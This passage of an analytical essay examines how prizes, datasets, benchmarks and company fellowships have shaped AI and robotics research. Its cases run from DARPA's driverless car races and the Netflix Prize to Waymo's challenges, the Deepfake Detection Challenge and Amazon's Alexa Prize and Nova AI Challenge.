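Carnegie Mellon had relied more on preparation. For the 2004 race, its team mapped about 50,000 square miles around the possible routes, and human experts helped plan a safe path, according to Urmson (2004). The 2005 race showed that Stanley's team, formed in July 2004, could use learning to catch up with much more experienced roboticists in 15 months. Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles finished close behind Stanley, so the race did not prove that learning was the only way to win.

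Few of Stanford's ideas were entirely new. Thrun and colleagues cite road-finding research from the early 1990s, including work by Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon, who had trained a system on examples of a person driving. In its 2004 report, DARPA described earlier researchers as seeking "fundamental understanding" with slow prototypes that they expected faster computers to speed up later. Thrun and colleagues found that the race's need for speed ruled out many of the older methods. DARPA's rule shifted research towards fast, reliable driving and away from harder problems that the race left out. Officials even paused a slower vehicle when another needed to pass, so no team had to deal with a moving car until 2007.

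### From the races to robotaxis

In 2009 Google started a driverless car project under Thrun and staffed it largely with people from the races. Chris Urmson had been technical director of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007. Mike Montemerlo and Dmitri Dolgov had worked on Stanford's car, Junior, and Anthony Levandowski had entered a self-balancing motorcycle in the desert races. Google's founders set the team a challenge much like DARPA's: to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over. The project became Waymo in 2016, and Dolgov later became its co-chief executive. Other veterans of the races helped found the driverless vehicle companies Aurora, Argo AI, Nuro and Zoox.

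The races also led to an important sensor. David Hall, who owned the loudspeaker company Velodyne, entered the desert races with his brother as Team DAD. For 2005 they built a spinning unit with 64 lasers that scanned all around the vehicle. Their truck covered only 26 miles and won nothing, but rival teams wanted the sensor. Junior carried one in 2007 (Montemerlo 2008), as did Boss. Google then used Velodyne's lasers on its early cars.

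In *Jump-Starting Innovation*, Amato counts the races among DARPA's most effective projects. William Whittaker, who led the Carnegie Mellon teams, thought the races mainly changed what people believed was possible. "Once the perception of what's possible changes, it never goes back," he told Electronic Design in *Boss collects 2 million paycheck DARPA Urban Challenge*. The careers of the Google engineers are stronger evidence of the races' influence, since a company could hire a whole group of people who had already built cars together.

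The driverless car industry might have developed even without the races. Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove a Mercedes to Denmark and back in 1995, mostly under computer control and at up to 175 kilometres an hour. That year a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States, while people worked the pedals. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics notes that these systems still needed frequent human help. Even so, they gave car makers a working technology to build on.

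DARPA had also paid for much of that technology through ordinary contracts. It funded an Autonomous Land Vehicle this way in the 1980s, and in 2004 it started another contract programme, on robots that learn to cross rough ground. For the 2007 race it gave 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance, so the most realistic of the three contests was partly a grant scheme. In its 2004 report, DARPA doubted that there would be much progress without either the race or "substantial new investment", so larger contracts might have worked as well.

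Google spent about $1.1 billion on its driverless car project between 2009 and 2015, while DARPA's three races paid out $5.5 million in prizes. Even so, Waymo did not charge for rides until 2018, and it opened a service without safety drivers to the public only in 2020, 13 years after the last race. Several well-funded rivals gave up, including Argo AI, which closed in 2022, and Cruise, whose robotaxis General Motors stopped funding in 2024.

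By the end of 2025 Waymo was running driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and it provided about 14 million trips that year. Baidu runs a similar service in several Chinese cities. As of late 2026, robotaxis are an established business, but they operate only in limited areas and account for a tiny share of car journeys. Waymo now also sponsors research contests based on data from its cars.

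The races probably brought robotaxis forward by some years, but they did little for their original goal of making a third of the US military's combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The military came nowhere near that target, and DARPA (2014) put the technology and car industries first in its list of those driving the field. If prizes give sponsors control of a research agenda, DARPA did not keep control of this one for long. It has continued to hold contests, including the recent AI Cyber Challenge in software security.

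### IBM's open-ended prize

In February 2016, IBM and XPRIZE announced the $5 million IBM Watson AI XPRIZE. Unlike DARPA, which had a goal it could state in a sentence, they let each team choose its own problem and asked it to show how people and AI could solve it together. IBM was then selling business software under the Watson name, so the contest also advertised a product.

About 150 teams entered, with projects in fields such as health, education and the environment. The three finalists worked on very different problems. Zzapp Malaria, from Israel, used satellite images and other data to find the pools where mosquitoes breed, then gave field workers an app to plan how to treat the pools. Aifred Health, from Canada, built a system to help doctors choose treatments for depression. Marinus Analytics, from the United States, searched online sex advertisements for signs of human trafficking.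 In June 2021 the judges gave Zzapp Malaria the $3 million grand prize, Aifred Health $1 million and Marinus Analytics $500,000.

The winners' work may well have been useful, but the contest shows little sign of having changed AI research. The judges had to compare projects on malaria, depression and trafficking, so the contest could not produce a shared task or score that other researchers might adopt. Marinus was also already two years old when IBM announced the prize, so its entry looks more like an existing project seeking money and attention than one the prize prompted. The largest change in AI during those five years came from the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, independently of the contest, and that now underlies most language models.

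An open-ended goal carries little risk of agenda capture because, like an open call for grants, it lets researchers keep working on their own questions. But a sponsor who wants to steer a field gets little for the money.

### Studies of inducement prizes

The best statistical evidence that inducement prizes lead to innovation comes from competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939, with about 15,000 entries and nearly 2,000 awards. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012) studied these competitions, using patents to measure innovation. In one version of their analysis, each extra medal was associated with an 8% rise in the number of patents. Medals mattered more than cash. Inventors spent about three times as much on development as the prizes paid.

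For part of the period covered by those competitions, the society rotated its prizes among types of machinery on a fixed schedule, which modern prizes usually don't do. A plough might come up one year and a steam engine another, whether or not inventors were excited about it. When a sponsor chooses the subject instead, it tends to pick one that is already attracting interest, so patents might have risen anyway. The link between prizes and patents was stronger under the rotation, which makes it more likely that the prizes caused the increase. Kudymowa and colleagues found no other study that tied inducement prizes to innovation this convincingly, though they doubted how far results from farm machinery would apply to a modern technology prize.

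Luciano Kay (2011) studied space prizes more closely but without a comparison group. He interviewed and surveyed teams in the Google Lunar X Prize, which offered $30 million for landing a private robot on the Moon, and looked back at the Ansari prize and a contest for lunar landers. The teams cared more about publicity, prestige and possible markets than about the prize money. Kay concluded that prizes could produce innovation that would not otherwise have happened, but that they made breakthroughs possible rather than causing them. Raising money also took some teams' time away from engineering. Google's prize expired in 2018 with no winner.

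Fiona Murray and colleagues (2012) studied the Progressive Automotive X Prize, sponsored by an insurance company. The contest offered $10 million for practical cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. In 2010 the organisers gave $5 million to Edison2 for a four-seat car, according to Live Science's *X Prize*. Murray and colleagues found that the contest was far messier than prizes are in economic theory. The organisers wanted publicity and public education as well as better cars, and they had to revise the rules during the contest. Even fuel economy was hard to define fairly, because miles per gallon was designed for petrol engines.

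Murray and colleagues also argued that a prize can succeed without a winner, or fail despite having one. This is sensible, and DARPA's 2004 race, which nobody won, is a good example of the first case. But the argument also lets sponsors claim success after almost any result, by citing either the attention the contest drew or the winning machine.

The closest study of the driverless car races is a doctoral dissertation by Sigurdson (2021). It covers more than 1,600 scientists and compares how publishing changed after the 2005 race for those who took part and for similar scientists who did not. Over the next ten years, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors per year than the comparison group, and they worked more often with people from other disciplines. This fits the idea that the race brought new people together. Stanford's paper on Stanley, for example, had 30 authors from a university,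 a car maker, a chip company and an investment firm. It is less clear that the race caused these differences, because people who choose to join a large team for a robot race may already be more inclined to collaborate.

Zorina Khan, an economic historian, is more sceptical about prizes in general. She found that sponsors in the 18th and 19th centuries never paid out most of the prizes they offered, and that judges were often arbitrary. Inventors with valuable ideas tended to patent them instead, leaving weaker inventions to compete for prizes. The Rethink Priorities reviewers replied that inventors today can usually seek both a prize and a patent. They recommended prizes mainly where the goal is clear, the way to reach it is unknown, and the market offers too little reward. They also advised sponsors to spend more on prestige and less on very large cash prizes. Stanley's race fits the first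 two conditions well, but Google's later spending suggests that the market for driverless cars soon offered enough reward.

Good comparisons are rare partly because a large prize happens once and everyone in the field hears about it at the same time. Researchers who stay out can still read the winners' papers or hire their students, so they are not a clean comparison group. Lasers and computers were also getting cheaper during DARPA's races, and teams might have improved between 2004 and 2005 for that reason alone. Successful contests also attract more study, which makes the average prize look better than it is.

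DARPA's records might allow a better test. In 2005 its staff visited 118 teams, scored their vehicles on a standard course and initially invited 40 to the qualifying event. Teams just above the cutoff were probably much like those just below it. If the invited teams in this group later published more about driverless vehicles or founded more companies, the invitation would be a likely cause. This comparison would not capture the full effect of holding the race, however, because the rejected teams had also built their vehicles to enter it.

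## Company datasets and leaderboards, 2006 to 2024

Far more people can enter a contest built on a dataset than could enter DARPA's desert races, because they need little more than a computer instead of a vehicle, sensors and somewhere to test them. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, published about 100 million film ratings from more than 480,000 customers. It offered $1 million to the first team to predict ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Until a team did so, it would pay $50,000 a year for the best progress, according to a copy of the rules posted by Jsoftware (2006). Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reported that the winners beat 40,000 other teams from 186 countries.

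### The Netflix Prize

Each entry in the public data gave a customer number, a film, a date and a rating from 1 to 5 stars. Netflix held back another 2.8 million ratings for the teams to predict, and scored the predictions by their root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² ]

Here n is the number of ratings. Because the formula squares each error, one large miss counts for more than several small ones. A program that is wrong by one star on each of three films has an RMSE of 1, while one that gets two films right but is wrong by three stars on the third has an RMSE of 1.73.

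Predicting each film's average rating gave a root mean squared error (RMSE) of about 1.05 stars. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9525. Netflix offered $1 million for cutting that error by 10%, or less than a tenth of a star, to about 0.857.

Netflix let teams submit predictions once a day. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a contestant's account from Caltech, explains that Netflix used half of the held-back ratings for a public leaderboard and kept the scores on the other half secret. Only the secret scores counted for the prize, because a team that kept adjusting its program to climb the leaderboard might fit quirks of the ratings behind it.

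Within a year of the contest's start, researchers at AT&T Labs had improved on Cinematch by 8.43% and won the first $50,000 progress prize. According to MathWorks, they had put in more than 2,000 hours, so the prize paid them less than $25 an hour. The remaining 1.57 percentage points took almost two more years. On 26 June 2009, a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which included the AT&T researchers, passed 10%. Under the rules, other teams then had 30 days to do better.

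The team's final entry was 10.06% better than Cinematch, with an RMSE of 0.8567. A rival team matched it 20 minutes later, according to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009), but the earlier entry won the tie.

### How the winners predicted ratings

A table with a row for each customer and a column for each of the 17,770 films would have about 8.5 billion cells, and the public ratings filled only 1.2% of them. The winners relied heavily on matrix factorisation to estimate the rest. This method gives every customer and film a short list of numbers, perhaps 50 each. One number might roughly measure how much action a film contains, and the matching number how much a customer likes action. Nobody chooses these meanings, and many of the numbers have no obvious meaning.

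To predict a rating, the program multiplies each of the customer's numbers (p) by the film's matching number (q) and adds the results to a simple starting estimate:

predicted rating = overall average + film adjustment + customer adjustment + (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …)

Suppose the average rating is 3.6 stars, this film usually gets 0.5 more, and this customer usually gives 0.3 less. The starting estimate is 3.8. If the customer's numbers are 1.0 and −0.5 and the film's are 0.6 and 0.4, multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which raises the prediction to 4.2 stars.

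The program starts with small random numbers. It compares its predictions with the known ratings, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A penalty for large numbers makes it less likely to memorise individual ratings. With 50 numbers for each customer and 50 for each film, about 25 million numbers summarise 100 million ratings.

No single method reached the target, so teams also blended many predictions into one. AT&T's 2007 entry combined 107 results, according to *Netflix: Winners and Losers* (2007). Blending helps because different programs make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose two programs each have an RMSE of 0.90 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, so they are usually wrong in the same way. Averaging their predictions still reduces the RMSE to about 0.877, a 2.5% improvement. That is a quarter of what the prize required,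 and it takes no new idea about films or viewers. Blending also gave rival teams a strong reason to merge.

### Rating accuracy and useful recommendations

When Netflix awarded the prize, it said the 10% gain would double customers' satisfaction with its recommendations, according to Popular Science. The company never used the full winning system. Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explained in *Netflix Recommendations* that its engineers had adopted two algorithms from the 2007 entry, after adapting them to handle more than 5 billion ratings and a constant supply of new ones. The engineers tested some of the later methods, but the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" (quoted in FlowingData's *Why $1m Netflix algorithm never went to production*). By then, Netflix was also moving from DVDs to streaming.

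Amatriain and Basilico still called the prize a great return on investment, citing the algorithms, the publicity and the people it helped Netflix hire. Both worked for Netflix, but the claim is plausible because the company spent little more than $1 million on prizes and got two working algorithms and worldwide attention.

A deeper problem was that accurate rating predictions do not necessarily make good recommendations. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. A recommender therefore needs to get the top of its list right. RMSE weights errors equally across all films, including those a member would dislike and no sensible system would show them. By 2015 Netflix still used algorithms from the contest to predict star ratings, but it based most recommendations on what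 members watched, and tested changes by whether members kept watching and subscribing.

Early in 2006, before the contest began, Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan argued in *Being Accurate Is Not Enough* that accuracy scores had harmed recommender research. In 2010 Yehuda Koren, one of the prize's winners, tested this objection with Paolo Cremonesi and Roberto Turrin. They found that a lower RMSE often did not produce a better short list of recommendations. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone did almost as well as some sophisticated methods.

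The Netflix Prize made rating prediction more popular. In *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, Koren and Bell credited the contest with raising interest in the field and wrote that matrix factorisation had become a first choice where methods based on similar users or films once dominated. Both were on the winning team, so they are not neutral. But other researchers had a good reason to work on the problem, because three years after its release the Netflix dataset was still the largest public collection of its kind, according to *Scalable collaborative filtering approaches for large recommender systems* (2009). Researchers had been predicting ratings since the 1990s, so Netflix expanded an existing line of work.

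The contest also attracted people from outside the field. Two of the seven winners, Martin Piotte and Martin Chabbert, were engineers in Montreal who had not worked on recommender systems before. The contestant who wrote the Caltech account was an analyst at a hedge fund. Changing topics was evidently easier here than in the medical fields Myers studied, since a newcomer could download the data and get a score the next day.

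### The cancelled sequel

Netflix had replaced customers' names with numbers, but Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov at the University of Texas found that customers could still be identified. Some customers had reviewed films under their own names on the website IMDb. The two researchers could match films, ratings and dates to find the same person in Netflix's data, then see everything else that person had rated there. They calculated that eight ratings would single out 99% of customers, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks.

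According to *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), the paper's first draft was released two weeks after Netflix published the data. Netflix still announced a second contest in August 2009, with data that would also include demographic details. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, objected that this would make customers even easier to identify. A group of customers sued under a law that forbids video rental firms from disclosing what people watch. Netflix cancelled the contest in March 2010, according to the Associated Press's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010).

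Netflix told the agency that it would give any future data only to researchers who signed a contract limiting its use, according to a letter by Mithal (2010), an official there. This was safer for customers, but it let Netflix decide who got the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov regretted the cancellation. They had expected a second release to be limited to customers who opted in, or to have better privacy protection. Outside researchers were left with old DVD ratings while Netflix worked on streaming.

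### Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge

In September 2019 Facebook, with partners including Microsoft and several universities, announced a contest to detect deepfake videos, in which AI has imitated or replaced a person's face or voice. Facebook hired more than 3,000 actors and used footage of them to make over 100,000 short clips for the contest. It ran the contest on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data science competitions. Prizes totalled $1 million, half of it for the winner. By the time the contest closed in 2020, 2,114 participants had submitted more than 35,000 models.

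For each clip, a model had to give the probability that it was fake. The score, called log loss, was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Lower scores were better, and a model that answered 50% every time would score 0.69. Giving a fake clip only a 1% chance of being fake would add 4.6 to the sum before averaging, so contestants had good reason to avoid extreme answers.

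Facebook also reported that the best model's accuracy was about 83% on the public test clips. On 10,000 hidden clips, the winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, scored about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. His model had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the model that took second prize had ranked 37th.

Some of this fall probably came from overfitting, in which a model learns details of the data it has seen that do not apply elsewhere. But half of the hidden clips came from the internet rather than from Facebook's actors, so models also faced unfamiliar lighting, editing and methods of forgery. The drop is therefore a good warning about how a detector would do outside the contest, but not a measure of overfitting. Organisers of later contests and benchmarks, including the ARC Prize for abstract reasoning and FrontierMath, also kept test questions secret.

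Even the hidden test was easier than Facebook's real problem in one respect. Half of its clips were fake, while nearly all videos on a social network are real. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is a deepfake, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both real and fake videos. Out of a million uploads, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag about 50,000 real videos. Only about one flagged video in 500 would be fake. Avoiding false alarms may matter more than overall accuracy to a company deciding which videos to remove, but the score that decided the prize gave false alarms no special weight.

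Entrants had to detect whether a finished clip was fake, a natural task for a company worried about deception on its network. The contest did little for the people deepfakes were already harming. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were non-consensual pornography. Viewers of such a video often know it is fake, so instead of a detector, the woman in it might need faster removal, a way to trace its maker, or a law under which to sue. The contest also did not cover ways to attach a secure record to genuine videos during filming.

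It is harder to say whether the prize drew researchers away from those problems. Forgery detection was an established topic, and many Kaggle contestants move from one contest to the next. Seferbekov, for example, specialised in image contests and did not leave research on victims' rights to enter this one. The contest gave Facebook a cheap way to learn that existing detectors were not reliable enough.

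### Waymo's annual challenges

In 2019 Google's driverless car offshoot, Waymo, released data from its cars' cameras and lasers. The first version had 1,000 driving sequences of 20 seconds each, with 12 million labels marking objects in three dimensions. From 2020 Waymo held annual contests on the data. Hind, van der Vlist and Kanderske studied the contests of 2020 to 2022 in *Challenges as catalysts* (2024).

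The three media scholars held two workshops at the University of Siegen in Germany. At the first, they tried to analyse the driving data but lacked the machine-learning skills, so they studied the documents around it instead, including contest rules, leaderboards, technical reports and winners' code. They did not interview any contestants. Their method is good for finding out what Waymo asked people to do, but it cannot establish why people entered or what they would have worked on otherwise.

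Waymo's first contest had five tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in camera images or tracking objects from frame to frame. For each task, Waymo offered $15,000, $5,000 and $2,000 for the top three places. The total was $110,000, less than the base pay of about $136,000 that Hind and colleagues found for one Waymo software engineer. By 2023 only winners received a prize, of up to $10,000 in Google Cloud credit.

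Many contestants were PhD students or recent graduates, and a surprising number came from Chinese universities and companies. Hind and colleagues suggest that the data and the chance to work on driverless cars attracted them. Teams also displayed high rankings on their code pages, as we would expect from students weighing what they could gain by entering.

Waymo's scoring rule also influenced which methods looked promising. A detection program draws a box around each car, and Waymo judged each box by dividing the volume where it overlapped the true box by the total volume the two covered. For vehicles, the result had to be at least 0.7. If a program draws a box of the right size around a four-metre-long car but places it one metre too far away, the boxes overlap for three metres and together cover five. The result is 0.6, so the program gets no credit for that car. The final score, average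 precision, combined how many of the program's boxes were right with how many of the real objects it found.

When Waymo added a camera-only task in 2022, it introduced a new score that tolerated some errors in distance. A single camera often misjudges distance, which lasers measure well, so the usual score would have counted many sensible guesses by camera-only programs as complete failures. Under the new score, research teams could show progress on a method that would have looked hopeless under the old one.

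Hind and colleagues argue that Waymo used the contests to direct outside researchers to problems that suited its own development plans, at much lower cost than hiring staff. This is plausible for tasks such as predicting where nearby cars will go. The camera-only task is a weaker example, because Waymo's own cars use lasers. Hind and colleagues also argue that the contests drew researchers towards Google's computing services. In 2021 one task required teams to measure their programs' speed on a particular Nvidia chip that Google rented out. But other cloud companies rented out the same chip, so the later switch from cash prizes to Google credit is better evidence.

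They also describe the contests as extremely incremental. The winning score for detecting objects in three dimensions rose from 0.7711 in 2020 to 0.7764 in 2021 and 0.7914 in 2022, when first and second place were 0.0018 apart. Teams had an incentive to make small changes to the last winner's method. The organisers of PASCAL VOC, an older image recognition contest, had warned that this could reduce the variety of methods, because a new idea may need years of work before it beats a mature one. But Waymo kept its leaderboard open after the deadline, and by November 2022 the top score had reached 0.8132, a slightly larger gain in a few months than in the two years between the 2020 and 2022 contests.

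Researchers had been working on tasks similar to Waymo's since 2012, using KITTI, a public collection of driving data. Many of Waymo's contestants would probably have studied object detection anyway. The company most clearly influenced which data they used, how they measured success and which variants of the problem they tried.

### Benchmarks and the rise of deep learning

The sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that benchmarks largely replaced slower ways of judging AI research, such as peer review and debate over theories. In their view, this helped deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, crowd out other methods. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, studied archives, and counted papers on five approaches among 90,000 published between 1993 and 2018.

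They trace the change to DARPA in the 1980s, which had for years given a few leading researchers large grants with little oversight. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager there, proposed that teams working on speech recognition compete on recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a team from Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a statistical model that estimated from examples which words were most likely. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly, and the next year it won easily.

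Similar contests spread to other parts of AI, and companies such as Netflix and Yelp began to sponsor them. A leading score on a dataset that reviewers knew gradually became almost a requirement for publishing at the main machine-learning conferences.

Papers in the 1990s often included a graph of how a program's accuracy improved as it saw more examples, so a method that learned from little data could stand out. Tables of final accuracy have mostly replaced those graphs, and a method that needs a tenth of the data but scores one point lower looks worse in such a table.

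In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below that of its nearest rival. Its design resembled a network from 1989, but it was much larger and ran on graphics chips. Koch and Peterson found that the number of papers on deep learning began rising sharply in 2013, while the number on each of the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so those approaches' share of the fast-growing field shrank. They argue that researchers made the safe career choice by making small improvements to the leading method. Large companies had the data and computers to keep making networks bigger, and little reason to pay for riskier ideas.

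The paper counts fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Flat numbers suggest that deep learning grew more by attracting newcomers than by drawing existing researchers away from their topics. Newcomers may have chosen it because it worked, and companies would have wanted accurate speech recognition and translation even without leaderboards. The timing also fits poorly with a simple version of the argument. By Koch and Peterson's account, benchmarks spread from the late 1980s, yet several rival methods flourished for the next 25 years. Benchmarks seem to have narrowed the field only once one method could keep improving with more data and computing power. Koch and Peterson accept this and attribute the narrowing to benchmarks, technology and company money together.

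Leaderboards evidently do not favour neural networks on every problem. Recommender systems had a famous benchmark and a rich company sponsor, but deep learning was slow to take over. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues report in *Deep learning for recommender systems* that deep learning at Netflix at first did no better than well-tuned older methods, and outperformed them only when they added many other kinds of data.

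Defenders of benchmarks reply that the older ways of judging research were neither open nor reliable. Koch and Peterson's own history supports them. Before the speech contests, DARPA's managers judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked, and a student of the right professor had a much better chance of funding. A shared test let BBN prove that a method experts looked down on was better. Neural networks later benefited in the same way. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that they had carried a stigma, and that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept them.

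This reply is convincing about exposing weak claims and letting newcomers in, but it does not answer the worry about who chooses the test. Academics created ImageNet and the government ran the early speech contests, so neither is evidence of company control. But Koch and Peterson report that companies and elite universities now produce most of the benchmarks AI researchers use. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who defends benchmarks as a driver of progress, acknowledges in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks serve industry's goals and give large technology companies an advantage. A university group can propose a better question about film recommendations or traffic, but only a company like Netflix or Waymo has the records to turn it into a test on the same scale.

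## Company fellowships, university contests and sponsored honours, 2005 to 2026

Companies or their partners choose who receives their fellowships and faculty awards, which gives them more say over who does the work than they have in a contest built on a public dataset, which anyone can enter. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that train most AI models, has funded doctoral students since 2002, and Google began giving research awards to professors in 2005. The amounts can be modest. By 2025 NVIDIA had awarded over 200 fellowships worth more than $7.3 million in total, or roughly $300,000 a year.

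### Doctoral fellowships

The programmes differ in who can put a student forward and how closely the student works with the company. Google, Microsoft Research and NVIDIA publish their current terms, and Amazon Science's *Amazon launches $68 million AI PhD Fellowship program* describes a newer scheme. For students in the United States, the terms are:

| Company | Who puts students forward | Money | Contact with the company |
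|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Universities, up to four students each | $85,000 a year for up to two years | No internship required |
| Microsoft | Students themselves, or a professor who names one | $47,000, paid once | Joint work with Microsoft researchers |
| NVIDIA | Students themselves | Up to $60,000 for one year | Summer internship before the award year |
| Amazon | Nine partner universities, which also choose the winners | $1.1 million a year to each university | A senior scientist as mentor |

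Google lists 11 research areas, from health to quantum computing, and judges proposals partly on their relevance to its own research. It makes no claim on fellows' inventions unless they also do an internship, and says the award does not improve their chances of a job. According to Boston University, $70,000 of the $85,000 goes towards tuition and fees, and fellows get a Google research mentor. Much of the money therefore covers costs that a university or a professor's grant might otherwise have paid.

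NVIDIA is more open about what it wants. One of its three criteria is "relevance to NVIDIA", which covers a project's potential to influence the design, performance or use of the company's future chips. It advises applicants to explain how they use its chips. It chose ten fellows for 2026–2027.

Amazon asks its partner universities to favour work with a substantial impact on practical AI problems. Of the $68 million, $48 million is credit for Amazon's cloud computing service, which costs Amazon less to provide than a university would pay for it. The remaining $20 million supports more than 100 students for two years. UCLA is one of the nine universities, and its Samueli engineering school reports that another 14 students there hold a separate Amazon fellowship, which includes an internship and work on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

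Microsoft has changed its approach the most. It paused the call for its earlier doctoral fellowship in 2023, according to UC San Diego's *Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship*. For 2026 it invited students, professors and postdoctoral researchers to apply to work on "research challenges" it had chosen. fundsforNGOs lists AI's effects on employment, misinformation and better ways to evaluate generative models among the subjects. Microsoft Research asks applicants to explain how their goals align with the challenge. The programme closely resembles the directed calls that Mancuso and Broström studied in Sweden, where applicants moved towards the funder's topic whether or not they won.

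Most of these fellowships probably do more to keep students on a topic than to draw them to it. NVIDIA tells applicants that they need at least one strong publication to be competitive, and that past winners typically had several. Google's American fellows must have finished their coursework. By that stage, a student usually has an adviser and a thesis topic. The fellowships may influence students earlier, when new students choose a topic in the hope of winning one, or later, when an internship leads to a job. AI companies' fellowships in safety research can also lead to jobs.

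### Faculty awards and changing topic lists

Amazon Research Awards pay professors $50,000 to $80,000, usually with cloud credits, according to University at Albany's *Amazon Science*. The cash is an unrestricted gift to the professor's institution, so Amazon influences research mainly by choosing the topics and the winners. In its autumn 2025 round, Amazon funded 68 researchers at 49 universities in 11 countries, under six calls that ranged from cryptography to sustainability (Amazon, 2026).

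Some calls relate closely to Amazon's business. The spring 2026 topics included "Amazon Security" and "Build on Trainium". UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* also lists "Build on Trainium: Responsible AI". A professor who studies the social effects of AI could apply, but would be adding to research on Amazon's chip. Amazon Science's *Amazon Research Awards opens Fall 2026 call for proposals* (2026) announced the latest round, which closed on 11 November.

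Amazon's repeated calls for proposals on AI for information security show how its requests have changed. In *AI for Information Security call for proposals*, for awards decided in early 2021, Amazon Science asked for work on detecting intrusions and malware, finding software vulnerabilities and protecting private data. It also named several general techniques, including causal inference and learning from unreliable labels. *Call for Proposals, AI for Information Security (Spring 2026)* highlights AI agents that help run security operations, automated responses to incidents, and the security of generative models. Both calls include detecting threats and vulnerabilities. The maximum cash award stayed at $80,000, while the maximum cloud credit doubled from $20,000 to $40,000.

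Google's fellowship headings have changed too. An older list from UC Santa Cruz includes computational neuroscience and mobile computing. Neither is a heading in 2026, although mobile computing is listed under human-computer interaction. Computer architecture is now a heading, and "Privacy and Security" has become "Privacy, Safety, and Security". In the language section, Google seeks work on agents that use software tools.

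These changes are poor evidence that sponsors lead the field. Generative models became the main subject of AI research between 2021 and 2026, and a security call that ignored them would have looked out of date. Amazon and Google seem mostly to have followed a change that their own and their rivals' products helped cause. Dropping a subject from a list can still affect the researchers who work on it, since computational neuroscientists now have one fewer place to apply, whatever Google's reason for removing the heading.

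### From the Alexa Prize to the Nova AI Challenge

Amazon has had more direct control over the subject of its university contests. In September 2016 it announced the Alexa Prize, a contest for student teams to build a "socialbot", a program that could chat about popular subjects through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The best team would win $500,000, and its university would get another $1 million if the program could keep up a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. Amazon gave about a dozen teams a $100,000 stipend each in advance.

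Alexa users in the United States could ask to chat, then talk to one of the programs and rate it from 1 to 5. The University of Washington won in 2017 with an average rating of 3.17 in the final and conversations of just over ten minutes. In 2021 the winner, Alquist from the Czech Technical University in Prague, averaged about 14 minutes. No team won the $1 million. General-purpose language models soon overtook these specialised programs, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the 20-minute goal look much more achievable.

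Loebner had also wanted programs that could hold an open-ended conversation, but academics mostly ignored his prize. Amazon made the goal attractive by paying teams before they started and giving them users. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), the company's account of its newest contest, attributes teams' interest in the earlier ones mainly to competition with other universities and the chance to work with live data. Amazon's staff did not test this belief, but it makes sense. A university group could hardly recruit thousands of strangers to talk to an experimental program, and real conversations change topic in ways that fixed test questions do not.

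Amazon later ran contests for programs that helped people with household tasks and for virtual robots that followed spoken instructions. In January 2025 it started the Nova AI Challenge, named after its Nova models. Some of the ten teams built coding assistants meant to refuse harmful requests and write secure code, and the others built automated testers that looked for failures. The teams tested one another's programs because Amazon did not let the public use the assistants, which might have given unsafe responses.

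All the assistants started from the same model, which Amazon had built for the contest with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Because an assistant that refused every request would be safe but useless, Amazon scored the code's usefulness as well as its security, and took off points for refusing too often. Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* reports that, after finals in June 2025, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won among the developers and Purdue University among the testers. Each team won $250,000 for its students. The runners-up, from the Czech Technical University and Nova University Lisbon, won $100,000 each.

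These prizes came to $700,000, an average of $70,000 per team. Every team also received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud credits on top of that, so the contest worked mostly as a grant. Getting in was the difficult part. Czech Technical University says in *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals* that its team competed against more than 90 universities, presumably counting applicants that were not among the ten.

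Several professors valued access to the model more than the cash. "Most academic teams simply don't have access to models of this caliber," said Gang Wang, who advised the Illinois team. Xiangyu Zhang of Purdue said that models anyone can download help with early work but rarely reflect what companies use. Amazon published both remarks in its announcement, and both advisers' teams had won, so they had little reason to criticise the contest. Still, the access does help safety research, since a weakness in a small academic model may not exist in a commercial one. The drawback is that ten strong university teams spent months working on a model and a scoring system that Amazon had designed.

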